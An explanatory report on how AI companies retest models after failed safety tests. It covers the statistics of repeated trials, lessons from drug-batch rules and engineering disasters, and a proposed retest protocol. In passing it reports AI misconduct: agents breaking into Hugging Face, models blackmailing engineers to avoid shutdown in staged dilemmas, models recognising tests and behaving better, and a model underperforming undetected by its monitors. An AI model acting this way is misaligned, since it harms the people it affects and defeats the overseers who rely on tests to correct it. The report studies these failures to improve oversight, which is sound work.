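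OpenAI cut off frontier models' internet access during training, which made it less dependent on finding every weakness. Jobs that need web pages now use stored copies. The company no longer has to prove that models can use a live connection safely, but it still has to show that they cannot escape from the offline system. OpenAI plans to keep the ban until better safeguards justify more access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company did not say what those improvements would be.

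### No known order to hurry a retest

There is no public record of an executive or investor ordering an AI company to hurry a retest, in the five cases or elsewhere, and no named employee is known to have described such an order.

Two events at OpenAI come fairly close to a rushed retest after a failed safety test. Before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI squeezed its tests into one week, but this was the first full round on the finished model and did not follow a failure. In April 2025, managers released an update to GPT-4o even though testers had expressed unease, but there was no retest.

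The lack of a documented order to hurry testing is weak evidence that nobody has ever given one. A launch date can also put pressure on testers without any order. They may choose a shorter retest because they expect managers to reject a longer one. Even a leaked schedule might show only that a retest took two days, not whether the testers had asked for ten.

Companies also have more reason to publicise caution than haste. OpenAI held a press briefing about its August safety measures. A company that kept its launch date by running a weak retest would have little reason to say so, and outsiders might never learn that the first test had failed.

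### When the launch date moved

In July 2025, Sam Altman indefinitely postponed the release of OpenAI's downloadable model, gpt-oss, shortly before it was due, according to Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*. The company had already delayed it by a month. Altman said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas again, and that he did not know how long this would take. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, 25 days after his announcement. Altman did not say that the model had failed a test, so the case is useful mainly as a comparison.

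| Case | Known time between warning and launch or restart | Who is known to have tested again | What happened to the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Unknown | Nobody before launch | OpenAI went ahead, then began withdrawing the update after 3 days |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Unknown | Anthropic | No known delay |
| OpenAI's downloadable model, July 2025 | 25 days | OpenAI, with outside review | Launch postponed |
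| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | 50 days until its successor's launch | OpenAI, on the successor | Launch cancelled |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards, November 2026 | 18 days | SecureBio | No known delay |
| OpenAI's training, August 2026 | 2 weeks, and longer for the largest run | OpenAI | Training paused |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | 11 days | OpenAI | Training paused |

The type of repair may explain some of the difference. OpenAI could improve GPT-6.2's refusals within a week, and the schedule had enough slack, planned or not, for SecureBio to test them before the launch. GPT-6.1's faults affected how the model approached long tasks, so OpenAI expected to need an investigation and more training. A company can keep its launch date after a serious warning if the repair is quick and the schedule leaves enough time for a retest.

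Whether a lab can reverse a launch probably matters too. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o on its own servers about a day after deciding to. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, which was one of Altman's reasons for delaying gpt-oss. Launching with some doubts is more reasonable when the lab can reverse the launch, but a reversal does not undo harm to people who used the model in the meantime.

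The strength of the evidence may also have mattered. The GPT-4o testers had a vague concern that contradicted good scores, while OpenAI had specific test results against GPT-6.1 and SecureBio could report a refusal rate of 2.1%. A manager can defend a delay more easily with a number, so companies have a reason to turn testers' doubts into measurements quickly, especially when a launch is close.

Another explanation is that OpenAI became more cautious after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The two training pauses and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 all came within about ten weeks of OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible. The company told reporters that the August safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, though the incident had made them more urgent. Politicians, journalists and many of OpenAI's own staff were also paying more attention to safety by then,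 so a delay may have benefited the company in ways it would not have a year earlier.

Seven events are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and they are not a random sample. Six come from OpenAI, which has had more publicised failures and has also published more about its delays. The seventh is an Anthropic launch with no known delay, but one case is too little evidence of how often the company moves its dates. None come from Google or other developers.

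## What can a hurried retest prove?

When a company reports that a repaired model passed its retest, it often leaves out how many times testers ran the test and whether they wrote new questions. The value of the pass depends on both. A model that still has the fault can pass because testers repeated the test until it did, because they ran too few trials to see the fault, because engineers fitted the repair to the old questions, or because the model detected the test and behaved better than usual. All of these are harder to rule out when time is short. Drug companies have long faced a similar problem when retesting failed batches, and American regulators have rules for it.

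### Testing until something passes

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a safety test can give a different result each time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that results also varied surprisingly widely after seemingly unimportant changes to how a model was fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular purpose.

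Suppose a model still has its fault but passes a noisy test 20% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails five in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it has about a 67% chance of passing at least once. With ten attempts, that rises to 89%. A team that allows up to five attempts and stops at the first pass will therefore catch the fault only about a third of the time, compared with 80% for a single attempt.

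Passing a hurried retest is weak evidence that the repair worked. Suppose half of all repairs work, a properly repaired model passes 95% of the time, and a model whose repair failed passes 20% of the time. A pass on a single planned attempt then raises the chance that the repair worked from 50% to about 83%. If the team allowed itself up to five attempts and reports only that the model passed, the chance is about 60%.

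The complete record would be far more useful than the passing result alone. A faulty model passes exactly once in five attempts about 41% of the time, while a repaired one does so about 0.003% of the time. Four failures and a pass are therefore strong evidence that the fault remains, and the team loses that evidence if it discards the failures.

Even without intending to cheat, someone may find a reason after each failure not to count it, such as a badly worded question or a server error.

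Repeated repairs cause a milder form of the same problem. If a retest wrongly passes a faulty model 5% of the time, and five repairs in a row fail to remove the fault, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five versions passes.

### How many clean runs are enough?

If a fault appears in 2% of runs, a team that runs the model 30 times has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of never seeing it. Thirty runs without a failure are therefore weak evidence that the fault is absent. With 300 runs, the chance of missing it falls to about 0.2%.

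Testers usually don't know how common the fault is, so they need to ask how common it could be without having shown up. Call its true rate p. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

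p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, testers would see n clean runs less than 5% of the time. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a trial has had a suspected side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible fault rate | Chance of missing a 2% fault | Failures per million uses at the highest plausible rate |
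|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 55% | 100,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 13% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.2% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically zero | 1,000 |

Even 300 clean runs give little assurance that a product with millions of users is free of rare faults. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did something seriously objectionable in about one coding task in 400. Testers would need about 1,200 clean tasks to claim they had ruled out a fault that common.

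A computer can finish 1,200 runs on short questions in an afternoon, but long tasks are harder to fit into a hurried retest. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated break-ins take about 15 hours each, so 300 of them would take 16 days if the testers could run only 12 at a time.

A rule that allows no failures can also be too strict. Suppose the repair has cut the fault to 0.2%, a rate the company has good reason to accept. The model still has about a 45% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs, and the team will be tempted to explain the failure away. If testers instead do 630 runs and accept up to two failures, they have the same 5% risk of passing a model with a 1% fault, but they reject the acceptable model only about 13% of the time. They have to set the number of allowed failures before they see the results.

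The 3/n limit assumes that the runs are independent and representative. Three hundred runs might be ten questions asked 30 times each. If the fault depends mainly on the question, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300, and the fault could still affect about a quarter of such questions. The questions must also resemble those the model will meet in use. An attacker doesn't send typical requests and may try thousands of wordings to find one that works, so a low average failure rate doesn't rule out a successful attack.

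The testers must also notice each failure. If the grading program misses half of the dangerous answers, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Passing the old questions

Running a test more times does not help if the engineers have fitted the repair to its questions. Anthropic has published unusually clear evidence of this. Its researchers had found that AI models sometimes did serious harm in staged dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4.

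Researchers generated scenarios that resembled the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. The model's average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a training set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

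A team that reran only those three tests would have reported an almost complete success. But training on look-alike scenarios did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such repairs "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero in the tests, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

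The researchers got better results from another repair, which trained the model on conversations where a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The model improved as much on the three tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and it also did better in a broader audit. The new examples looked much less like the tests, so it is more plausible that the model had learned something general.

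OpenAI had less success with a related method. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, its researchers trained models on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The training had an effect on tests similar to those documents, but the effect shrank as the tests became less similar, and it made no measurable difference when the models worked as agents. A team therefore has to check how far a repair extends, even if the engineers designed it to be general.

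Training directly against a known failure is sometimes the right choice. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. But a hurried team may treat a broad problem as a narrow one, because the narrow repair is quicker and will appear to have worked when the team retests with the old questions.

The simplest protection is to retest with new questions about the same danger, written by someone who did not work on the repair and kept from the engineers until the retest is over. Suppose a model gave dangerous help on 20 of 100 questions before the repair. If it now gives dangerous help on none of those 100 but on 14 of 100 new ones, the engineers have mostly taught it the old questions. SecureBio measured a jump in refusals from 2.1% to 100% on a single benchmark, and new questions could show whether a jump like that extends beyond the benchmark.

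Testers should also try close variants of the questions the model failed. They can translate a request, spread it over several messages, present it as fiction or give the model tools it did not have before. If the repaired model refuses a request in English but answers it in Portuguese, the engineers have probably not removed the cause of the failure.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company tested GPT-6 Astra by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which engineers call regression testing, and by having automated attackers look for new ones. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that set closely resembled the attacks in Astra's training, the improvement may not hold as well against unknown attacks.

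The repair may also have caused a new fault elsewhere. Fraser and colleagues note that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards even when the training examples are harmless. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites an experiment by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by 6.51% in one class of models. Much of this research concerns customers who adapt a finished model and aren't thinking about safety. A developer repairing a safety fault will probably be more careful, but still has to repeat tests that the old version passed.

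### When the model recognises the test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell safety tests and other evaluations from real use. Twelve models sorted 746 records of both kinds. The score was the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

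Those models were answering a direct question, so the scores do not show that they think about tests unprompted. Li and colleagues review evidence that some do. When tested for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. During Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, the share of cases in which it mentioned a test rose from 20% to 80%. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports much lower rates, although its tasks were not safety tests. In that study, 11 of 15 models showed signs of recognising a test in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. Such counts are minimums, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

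It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises results on both sides. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about tests in a model's written reasoning changed how often the model acted covertly. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues did something similar with several freely downloadable models and found small effects at most. The effect probably depends on the model and the kind of test.

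One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

A retest can miss a fault if the model recognises that it is being tested. In an invented example, suppose a fault appears in 2% of real uses, but the model recognises the retest in 80% of runs and behaves perfectly in those runs. The fault will then appear in only 0.4% of test runs, and the chance that it appears in none of 300 runs rises from 0.2% to about 30%. If the model recognised every run, no number of runs would reveal the fault.

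A hurried repair might make a model more likely to recognize the retest, because engineers who train it on scenarios resembling the failed test may also teach it what a test looks like. This is an inference, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that knowledge about tests, acquired in training, may make models behave more safely even if they never mention a test.

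A related weakness is that a model could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI found that when testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to do this, it could do so without its monitors noticing. The result doesn't show that the model does this without instructions.

Testers can reduce the problem by measuring how easily models identify the retest as a test and rewriting the tasks that look most artificial. They can also replay real conversations, as OpenAI already does. If they have access to a model's internal workings, they can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to behave differently during tests, and it then behaved as it did with real users. These methods take time that a hurried team may not have, and none guarantees that the model will behave the same way after launch.

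### "Testing into compliance"

A drug company has to test each batch of tablets before selling it. The tablets may have to contain between 90% and 110% of the stated amount of the active ingredient. If a test gives 89%, the batch may be too weak, or the analyst may have made a mistake. Another test costs far less than throwing away the batch.

In *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey considered what a company may do after a failed test. When a chemical test failed and Barr's laboratory could not find an error, two more analysts retested the sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged the three results and released the batch as long as the average also passed.

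Judge Alfred Wolin rejected this procedure, but he also rejected the government's view that one unexplained bad result must always disqualify a batch. A company had to investigate before it retested, and the number of retests was a matter of scientific judgement. He noted, based on an FDA inspector's testimony, that three passes out of four, or five out of six, could not overcome an unexplained failure, but that seven out of eight possibly could. Testing also had to stop at a point the company had set in advance.

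The judge ordered Barr to recall 12 of the 15 batches in dispute. One recalled batch contained aspirin and codeine. Of the first ten tablets tested, one had a codeine result of 64.8, below the minimum of 75. Barr tested fifty more tablets and all of them passed, but this did not show that the low result was a mistake. The judge still ordered a recall, because nothing suggested that the first ten tablets were unrepresentative and the product had failed similar tests before. But he let Barr keep another batch on the market after the company had thoroughly investigated that batch's failures and found that analysts had not followed the test procedure.

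The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, now has detailed guidance on these cases. *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes companies that repeat a test until the product passes and then disregard the failures without scientific justification. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and considers it unscientific and objectionable. The guidance is not binding, but the underlying regulations require companies to investigate unexplained failures and reject products that do not meet their specifications.

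Under the guidance, the laboratory first looks for an error in the test, and it can discard the failing result only if it finds clear evidence of one. Otherwise the company carries out a full investigation, which may include retests by a second, equally experienced analyst. The company sets the maximum number of retests in writing beforehand and does not change it in response to the results. Everyone who decides on the batch sees every result, including the failures.

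In one FDA example, a first result of 89% is followed by 90% and 91%. The average is an acceptable 90%, but the new results tend to confirm that the batch is weak. In another, a first result of 89.5% is followed by seven results close to 99%. If a thorough investigation finds nothing wrong with that batch, the company might reasonably release it, though the FDA still tells companies to err on the side of caution.

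An article in BioPharm International criticized how these rules came about, blaming the "peculiar judicial conclusions" in the Barr case, and the FDA's response to them, for turning a minor quality control problem into a major one. Even so, the article called repeated testing until a sample passes the most significant abuse of statistics in the field.

### A protocol for AI retests

An AI company could adapt the drug rules as follows.

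1. Before testing begins, write more questions than the first test needs and lock some of them away. The FDA advises companies to take a large enough sample for extra tests, for much the same reason. This saves days if the model fails.
2. When the model fails, keep that exact version, along with the questions, answers, settings and marks.
3. Investigate before running the test again. Discard the failure only if there is specific, written evidence that the test was at fault, and check whether the same error affected any passes.
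4. Look for the cause of the fault, and check whether other versions or models share it.
5. Write the retest plan before anyone sees how the repaired model performs. State how rare the fault must be, how many runs the test will include, how many failures are acceptable and how many repairs the company will try before it gives up the launch date.
6. Give the retest to people who did not make the repair. They use the failed questions, the locked-away questions and close variants, and repeat the wider tests that the repair could have affected.
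7. Check whether the model seems to recognise the retest, and treat a pass with suspicion if it does.
8. Run the planned retest once. If the model fails again, start a new round with new questions and count it towards the limit.
9. Give the people who make the release decision every result from every round, and publish the number of rounds in the system card.

The number of runs in step 5 should depend on the number of rounds. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* describes a formula for clean results that also works for confidence levels other than 95%. Suppose the company wants to rule out a 1% fault and allows five rounds. With 300 clean runs per round, the chance of a false pass in at least one round could reach 23%. With 460, the risk is about 1% per round, which keeps the total just under 5%.

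A team with three days left could still do much of this if it had prepared the questions and plan beforehand. It probably could not find the cause of a broad fault, repair it and repeat the slower tests. Under the protocol, the retest would then be unfinished, and the company would have to report it as unfinished.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

An AI retest usually follows a repair, so it is closer to testing a reprocessed drug batch than to an ordinary drug retest, which usually uses the same material as the failed test. American regulations require a reprocessed batch to meet all the relevant standards before the company can use it. The closest equivalent for AI would be to repeat the whole set of safety tests, at least after further training. Each company's own rules determine who can insist on that.

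Chemists also expect two samples from a well-mixed batch to give nearly the same result, but an AI model can behave well on one request and dangerously on the next. The codeine tablets are therefore a better comparison than the 89% result, because one failure and fifty passes can all be correct test results. A team that finds one dangerous answer among fifty harmless ones should not assume that the dangerous one is a testing error.

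An AI model may also detect that it is being tested, and its users may search through millions of outputs for a bad one. Neither happens with tablets, so an AI retest needs steps that the drug rules do not include.

Drug makers have more settled standards than AI developers. They can look up the required strength of many products in an official reference book, and government inspectors can check their records. An AI developer often chooses both the test and the pass mark. It also has more at stake in a single decision. A drug factory that rejects one batch can sell the next, while an AI company that rejects its launch candidate may have nothing new to sell for weeks.

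Every copy of a model is identical, unlike batches of tablets, which vary slightly. So once testers have thoroughly examined a launch candidate and its safeguards, they do not have to repeat the work for each copy, as long as the company releases exactly what they tested.

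## What happened when engineers in other industries hurried a follow-up test?

No AI company is known to have published the full history of a retest that went wrong, but official inquiries have reconstructed such histories in other industries. Three well-documented cases are the main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope, the Mars Polar Lander and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. In each case, a test gave a warning or had to be repeated before the failure. Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so these cases cannot show how often a shortened retest does no harm. But the investigators could read the notebooks, question the staff and, for Hubble, repeat the old measurements.

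### Hubble's mirror and the one trusted instrument

The space shuttle carried Hubble into orbit in April 1990, and within two months NASA announced that the telescope could not focus properly. Its 2.4-metre main mirror was too flat towards the edge, and the error was ten times larger than the specification allowed. Lew Allen, the director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), led the board of investigation that wrote NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990).

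The optics company Perkin-Elmer had shaped the mirror in cycles. Technicians reflected light off the surface, compared the result with an optical template and polished away the difference. The template came from a reflective null corrector, a device made of two small mirrors and a lens. Its parts had to be positioned to within a hundredth of a millimetre. The lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place, so the technicians polished the mirror very accurately into the wrong shape.

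They had set the position of the lens by reflecting light off the end of a metal rod. A cap with a small hole covered the end of the rod, and some of the cap's non-reflective coating had broken off. The board thought the light had most likely bounced off the cap instead of the rod. When the technicians tried to put the lens in the measured position, the adjusting screws couldn't move it far enough, so somebody added spacers. That should have prompted a formal review. NASA's representative remembered approving one, but the board found no record of it.

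Two other instruments showed the fault. One, the inverse null corrector, imitated a perfect mirror, so the main device should have found no error when technicians placed the corrector underneath it. Instead, they saw the pattern of a focusing error every time, and they blamed the corrector. The other instrument, made only of lenses, showed the same kind of error when staff used it to measure the curve at the centre of the finished mirror. They dismissed that result because they considered the instrument less precise than the main device.

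Their explanation had some basis. Perkin-Elmer wanted to measure the mirror to within 0.01 of a wavelength of light and believed that only the main device could do so. The inverse null corrector also had a small fault. But the mirror was wrong by about 0.4 of a wavelength. The lens instrument was accurate to 0.02 and the inverse null corrector to 0.14, so either could detect an error of that size.

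Perkin-Elmer's engineers called the main device "certified" and the other two "uncertified". Nobody had defined these terms, and the board found no record that anyone had certified the main device. The obvious check was to measure the position of the lens again. The designers had intended this to be possible at any time, but the measuring rod for the larger mirror was a single long piece that would not fit into the assembled device, and nobody took the device apart.

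In July 1990, the board investigating the Hubble Space Telescope's flawed mirror put the inverse null corrector back under the main testing device. It produced a pattern virtually identical to one in an employee's notebook from June 1982. There had been eight years to run another test before the telescope's launch, partly because the loss of the shuttle Challenger delayed it. But the extra time was of little use, because the people who knew about the odd readings had already explained them away and those who could have ordered a test didn't know about them.

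### Cost and schedule at Perkin-Elmer

The board found that during 1981 and early 1982, the estimated cost of Perkin-Elmer's contract rose several-fold, the schedule slipped badly and the telescope was at risk of cancellation. The board thought these troubles had probably distracted managers from the mirror, and concluded that concern about cost and schedule "further inhibited consideration of independent tests".

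Perkin-Elmer had planned from the start to rely on one device, and NASA had agreed. Late in the project, an advisory group warned that a gross error was possible and suggested simple tests to look for one. Managers did not seriously consider them. According to the board, this was mainly because nobody believed such an error could happen, but also because of cost and schedule. Cost had a more direct effect after the polishing, when managers abandoned the final review of the data and reassigned the team to save money.

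Rejecting the most thorough test was easier to defend, because testing the assembled telescope at full accuracy would have cost about as much as its whole optical system. But a much cruder test would have revealed an error this large. NASA had also paid Eastman Kodak to make a spare mirror, which Kodak checked by different methods. The project could have used that mirror or Kodak's instruments as a cross-check.

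Divided responsibility explains the failure at least as much as the schedule does. The scientists who had designed the test equipment worked outside the division that used it and did not see the conflicting readings. That division kept its measuring area locked, and quality inspectors from NASA and Perkin-Elmer could not get in at critical times. Perkin-Elmer's inspectors also reported to the manager of the project they were inspecting. Some of the division's staff were deeply worried about the readings, but the board found no sign that they had formally raised their concerns outside the division.

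Later accounts give the schedule a larger role. A course synopsis from the University of Arizona (2016) claims that a tight schedule and budget prevented full, independent testing. This goes beyond the board's finding, since Perkin-Elmer had left independent tests out of its original plan. Astronomy's *Techno-turkey* quotes the space policy analyst John Logsdon, who thinks NASA "was not being honest with itself or anyone else". He was criticising the agency's general approach to planning rather than the mirror error specifically. The Los Angeles Times (1990) stayed closer to the inquiry, reporting Allen's statement that senior staff at Perkin-Elmer had dismissed the data as the product of faulty test equipment.

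### The Mars lander's legs

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concluded that the lander had probably switched off its engines about 40 metres above the ground. It would then have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled when the foot touched the ground. The lander's computer read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a landing if two readings in a row were positive. The computer had to react quickly because engines that kept firing after touchdown could tip the lander over. But the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up.

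The computer was supposed to ignore the sensors until the lander was 40 metres from the ground. It waited until then to act on a landing signal, but it had been recording signals since before the legs unfolded, and it never erased the false one. At 40 metres it also checked for faulty sensors by looking for any that were still giving a signal. The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed the check, and the computer could then act on the old record and stop the engines.

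In tests of the legs, the false signals lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two positive readings, and one shorter than 10 milliseconds never would. For signals in between, the result depended on timing, so a 16-millisecond signal would falsely indicate a landing about 60% of the time.

After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander in a cold vacuum chamber. JPL reports that one leg would have stopped the engines in the first trial, and two would have in the second. The later lander's software already contained the fix, a single step that erased the old signal.

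### Which test did the engineers fail to repeat?

Engineers had tested the unfolding of Mars Polar Lander's legs before launch, but with the touchdown sensors wired incorrectly. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that an independent panel led by Tom Young, a former Lockheed Martin executive, found that the wiring mistake had hidden the false signals and that nobody had repeated the tests with the sensors correctly wired. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) identifies the missing test as the full leg deployment, which engineers did not repeat after correcting the wiring.

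A smaller check after the repair, such as pushing each foot upwards and looking for the right signal, would have missed the fault. It would have shown that the wiring worked, but the fault appeared only when the legs unfolded. NASA concluded from the accident that engineers should rerun a test after correcting a fault in the test itself, or after changing the hardware or software, unless they have a clear reason not to.

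Even a repeated leg test might not have saved the lander if engineers had looked only at the legs. A June 1997 test of the parts had already shown signs of the false signal, but the software still did not allow for it. Engineers would have had to run the repeat with the real landing software and then either check what the computer recorded or continue the simulated descent to 40 metres. JPL's board found that the project had not tested the touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration.

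The requirements for the whole lander stated that the computer must not use the touchdown data until the lander was close to the ground, but the more detailed software requirements left this rule out. As a result, the programmers may not have known that they needed to erase earlier signals, and the testers had no such rule to check. The engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the meetings where colleagues reviewed the software line by line.

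JPL had one more chance to find the fault after it lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999. It gathered more than 50 senior experts to look for dangers to the lander, and they listed a premature engine shutdown as a possible failure. Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, then described how it had designed and tested the software. The experts relied on that account and had no remaining concerns, even though the critical test had never taken place.

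### A half-price mission

Money and time were unusually short on this project. NASA wanted the lander for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier mission that was already cheap. Many development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. One person often covered a whole technical area. JPL's board concluded that these conditions had damaged communication between groups and left too little time to think about the side effects of everyday decisions.

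The evidence of schedule pressure is stronger here than in the Hubble case, but it concerns the project as a whole. The board does not report that anyone skipped the second leg test to save time. The engineers may have thought they had fixed a wiring fault and that the legs already worked.

Managers did knowingly drop a test of Deep Space 2, a pair of small probes that travelled with the lander and were also lost. The test would have crashed a complete, powered probe into a target to see whether it survived. They dropped it partly because of the schedule and partly because they thought the hardware would be more useful in tests that did not destroy it. Senior officials at JPL and NASA agreed. The board could not establish why the probes failed, so nobody knows whether the test would have saved them.

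Young's panel estimated that the two Mars missions had received about 30% too little money, according to press reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions* reported that the software flaw had "almost certainly" caused the loss. JPL's board also had little doubt, but it noted that no flight data confirmed the explanation, a caveat repeated in SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. The lander had sent no data during its descent because the project had left out the necessary equipment to save money.

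### A pressure test at the Macondo well

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. BP owned most of the well and ran the operation, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had pumped cement into the bottom of the well to keep oil and gas out. Heavy drilling mud was also holding the oil and gas down. Before removing more of the mud, the crew had to find out whether the cement would hold without it.

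They used a negative pressure test, in which the crew replaces some of the mud with lighter seawater so that the pressure inside the well falls below the pressure in the surrounding rock. The crew then opens a pipe at the top until the pressure drops to zero, closes it and waits. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows out, while a rise in pressure means something is leaking in.

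The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama set up, reconstructed the test in this order. Pressures are in pounds per square inch (psi).

1. At about 5 p.m., the crew opened the drill pipe, the long pipe running down into the well. They could not get the pressure below 266 psi, and it jumped to 1,262 when they closed the pipe. Fluid was also leaking past a rubber seal around the pipe, so they tightened the seal.
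2. They opened the drill pipe again and reached zero. After they closed it, the pressure rose to at least 773 psi.
3. They tried a third time and reached zero again. This time the pressure rose to 1,400 psi.
4. The crew and BP's two supervisors on the rig discussed the readings. A senior member of the drilling crew attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above the rubber seal pressed down on it and squeezed the fluid below.
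5. One of the BP supervisors asked for a second test on the kill line, a narrower pipe leading into the same part of the well. The crew brought its pressure to zero and watched it for 30 minutes, and nothing flowed. The drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi.
6. At about 8 p.m., the supervisors declared the test a success, and the crew went on to replace more of the mud with seawater.

Oil and gas reached the rig less than two hours later. The explosion and fire killed 11 people, and the well leaked into the Gulf for 87 days.

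The second test was a sensible idea, but the supervisors misread the result. Both pipes opened into the same space, so their pressures should have matched. Readings of zero on one and 1,400 on the other meant that something was wrong with at least one of them. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout* reports that the commission suspected a clog in the kill line from spacer, a thick fluid the crew had pumped between the mud and the seawater. A clogged line would show no flow even if the well was leaking badly.

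The bladder effect could not explain the difference either, because a squeeze from above would have raised the pressure in both pipes. Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* says that one of the supervisors still believed this explanation several days after the explosion and repeated it in an email to senior engineers. A BP vice-president replied with a string of question marks. BP's *Accident Investigation Report* (2010) also concluded that the people on the rig had accepted the test without establishing that the well was sound.

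### Forty-three days late

The rig was 43 days late for its next job, and BP was paying about $500,000 a day to lease it, not counting other contractors. In a letter reproduced by the law firm Siskinds, a congressional committee told BP that the delay appeared to have created pressure to take shortcuts. At that price, another half-hour test would have cost about $10,000 in rent, and a full day of investigation about $500,000. These sums were small compared with the cost of losing the well, but the supervisors would have had to justify the delay to managers who already knew the project was late.

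The commission found that many of the risky decisions at Macondo had saved time and money, including the failure to investigate the test. That finding doesn't show that anyone meant to take a risk to save time. Fred Bartlit, the commission's chief lawyer, said in November 2010 that his team had found no case in which someone consciously put money before safety.

Missing procedures were another cause. Neither the government nor the industry had a standard way to run or interpret the test, and the regulations did not require it. BP and Transocean had not formally trained their staff in it, and BP did not require its supervisors to call the engineers on shore when a result was confusing. BP had also recently reorganised its drilling staff, and a BP manager asked in an email at the time, "What is my authority?" Bartlit Beck says the reorganisation seems to have affected decisions in the weeks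 before the explosion.

*BP Fixed a Negative Pressure Test Before the Well Blew* (2010), a blog post by emptywheel from the month after the explosion, suggests in its headline that BP rigged the result. The post reports that 15 barrels of liquid came back during the test when the crew expected five, and that the crew moved to the kill line after an unacceptable result on the drill pipe. BP had told the regulator beforehand that it would use the kill line, so the supervisor who asked for the second test may just have been following the permit, rather than testing until something passed.

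The National Academies blamed the decision to go ahead despite repeated tests that pointed to failed cement. The crew had already run plenty of tests and needed to explain the readings before removing any more mud.

### Three incomplete checks

| Case | What staff skipped | What took the place of evidence | What a complete retest would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble | Remeasuring the lens position and investigating the conflicting readings | The belief that the other instruments were faulty or too imprecise | A lens 1.3 mm out of place and a badly shaped mirror |
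| Mars Polar Lander | Unfolding the legs again with the sensors correctly wired | The corrected wiring and a description of earlier tests | A false landing signal, and probably an early engine shutdown if the landing software was running |
| Deepwater Horizon | Finding out why the two pipes disagreed, then repeating the test | The "bladder effect" and a reading of zero on the kill line | Oil and gas leaking into the well |

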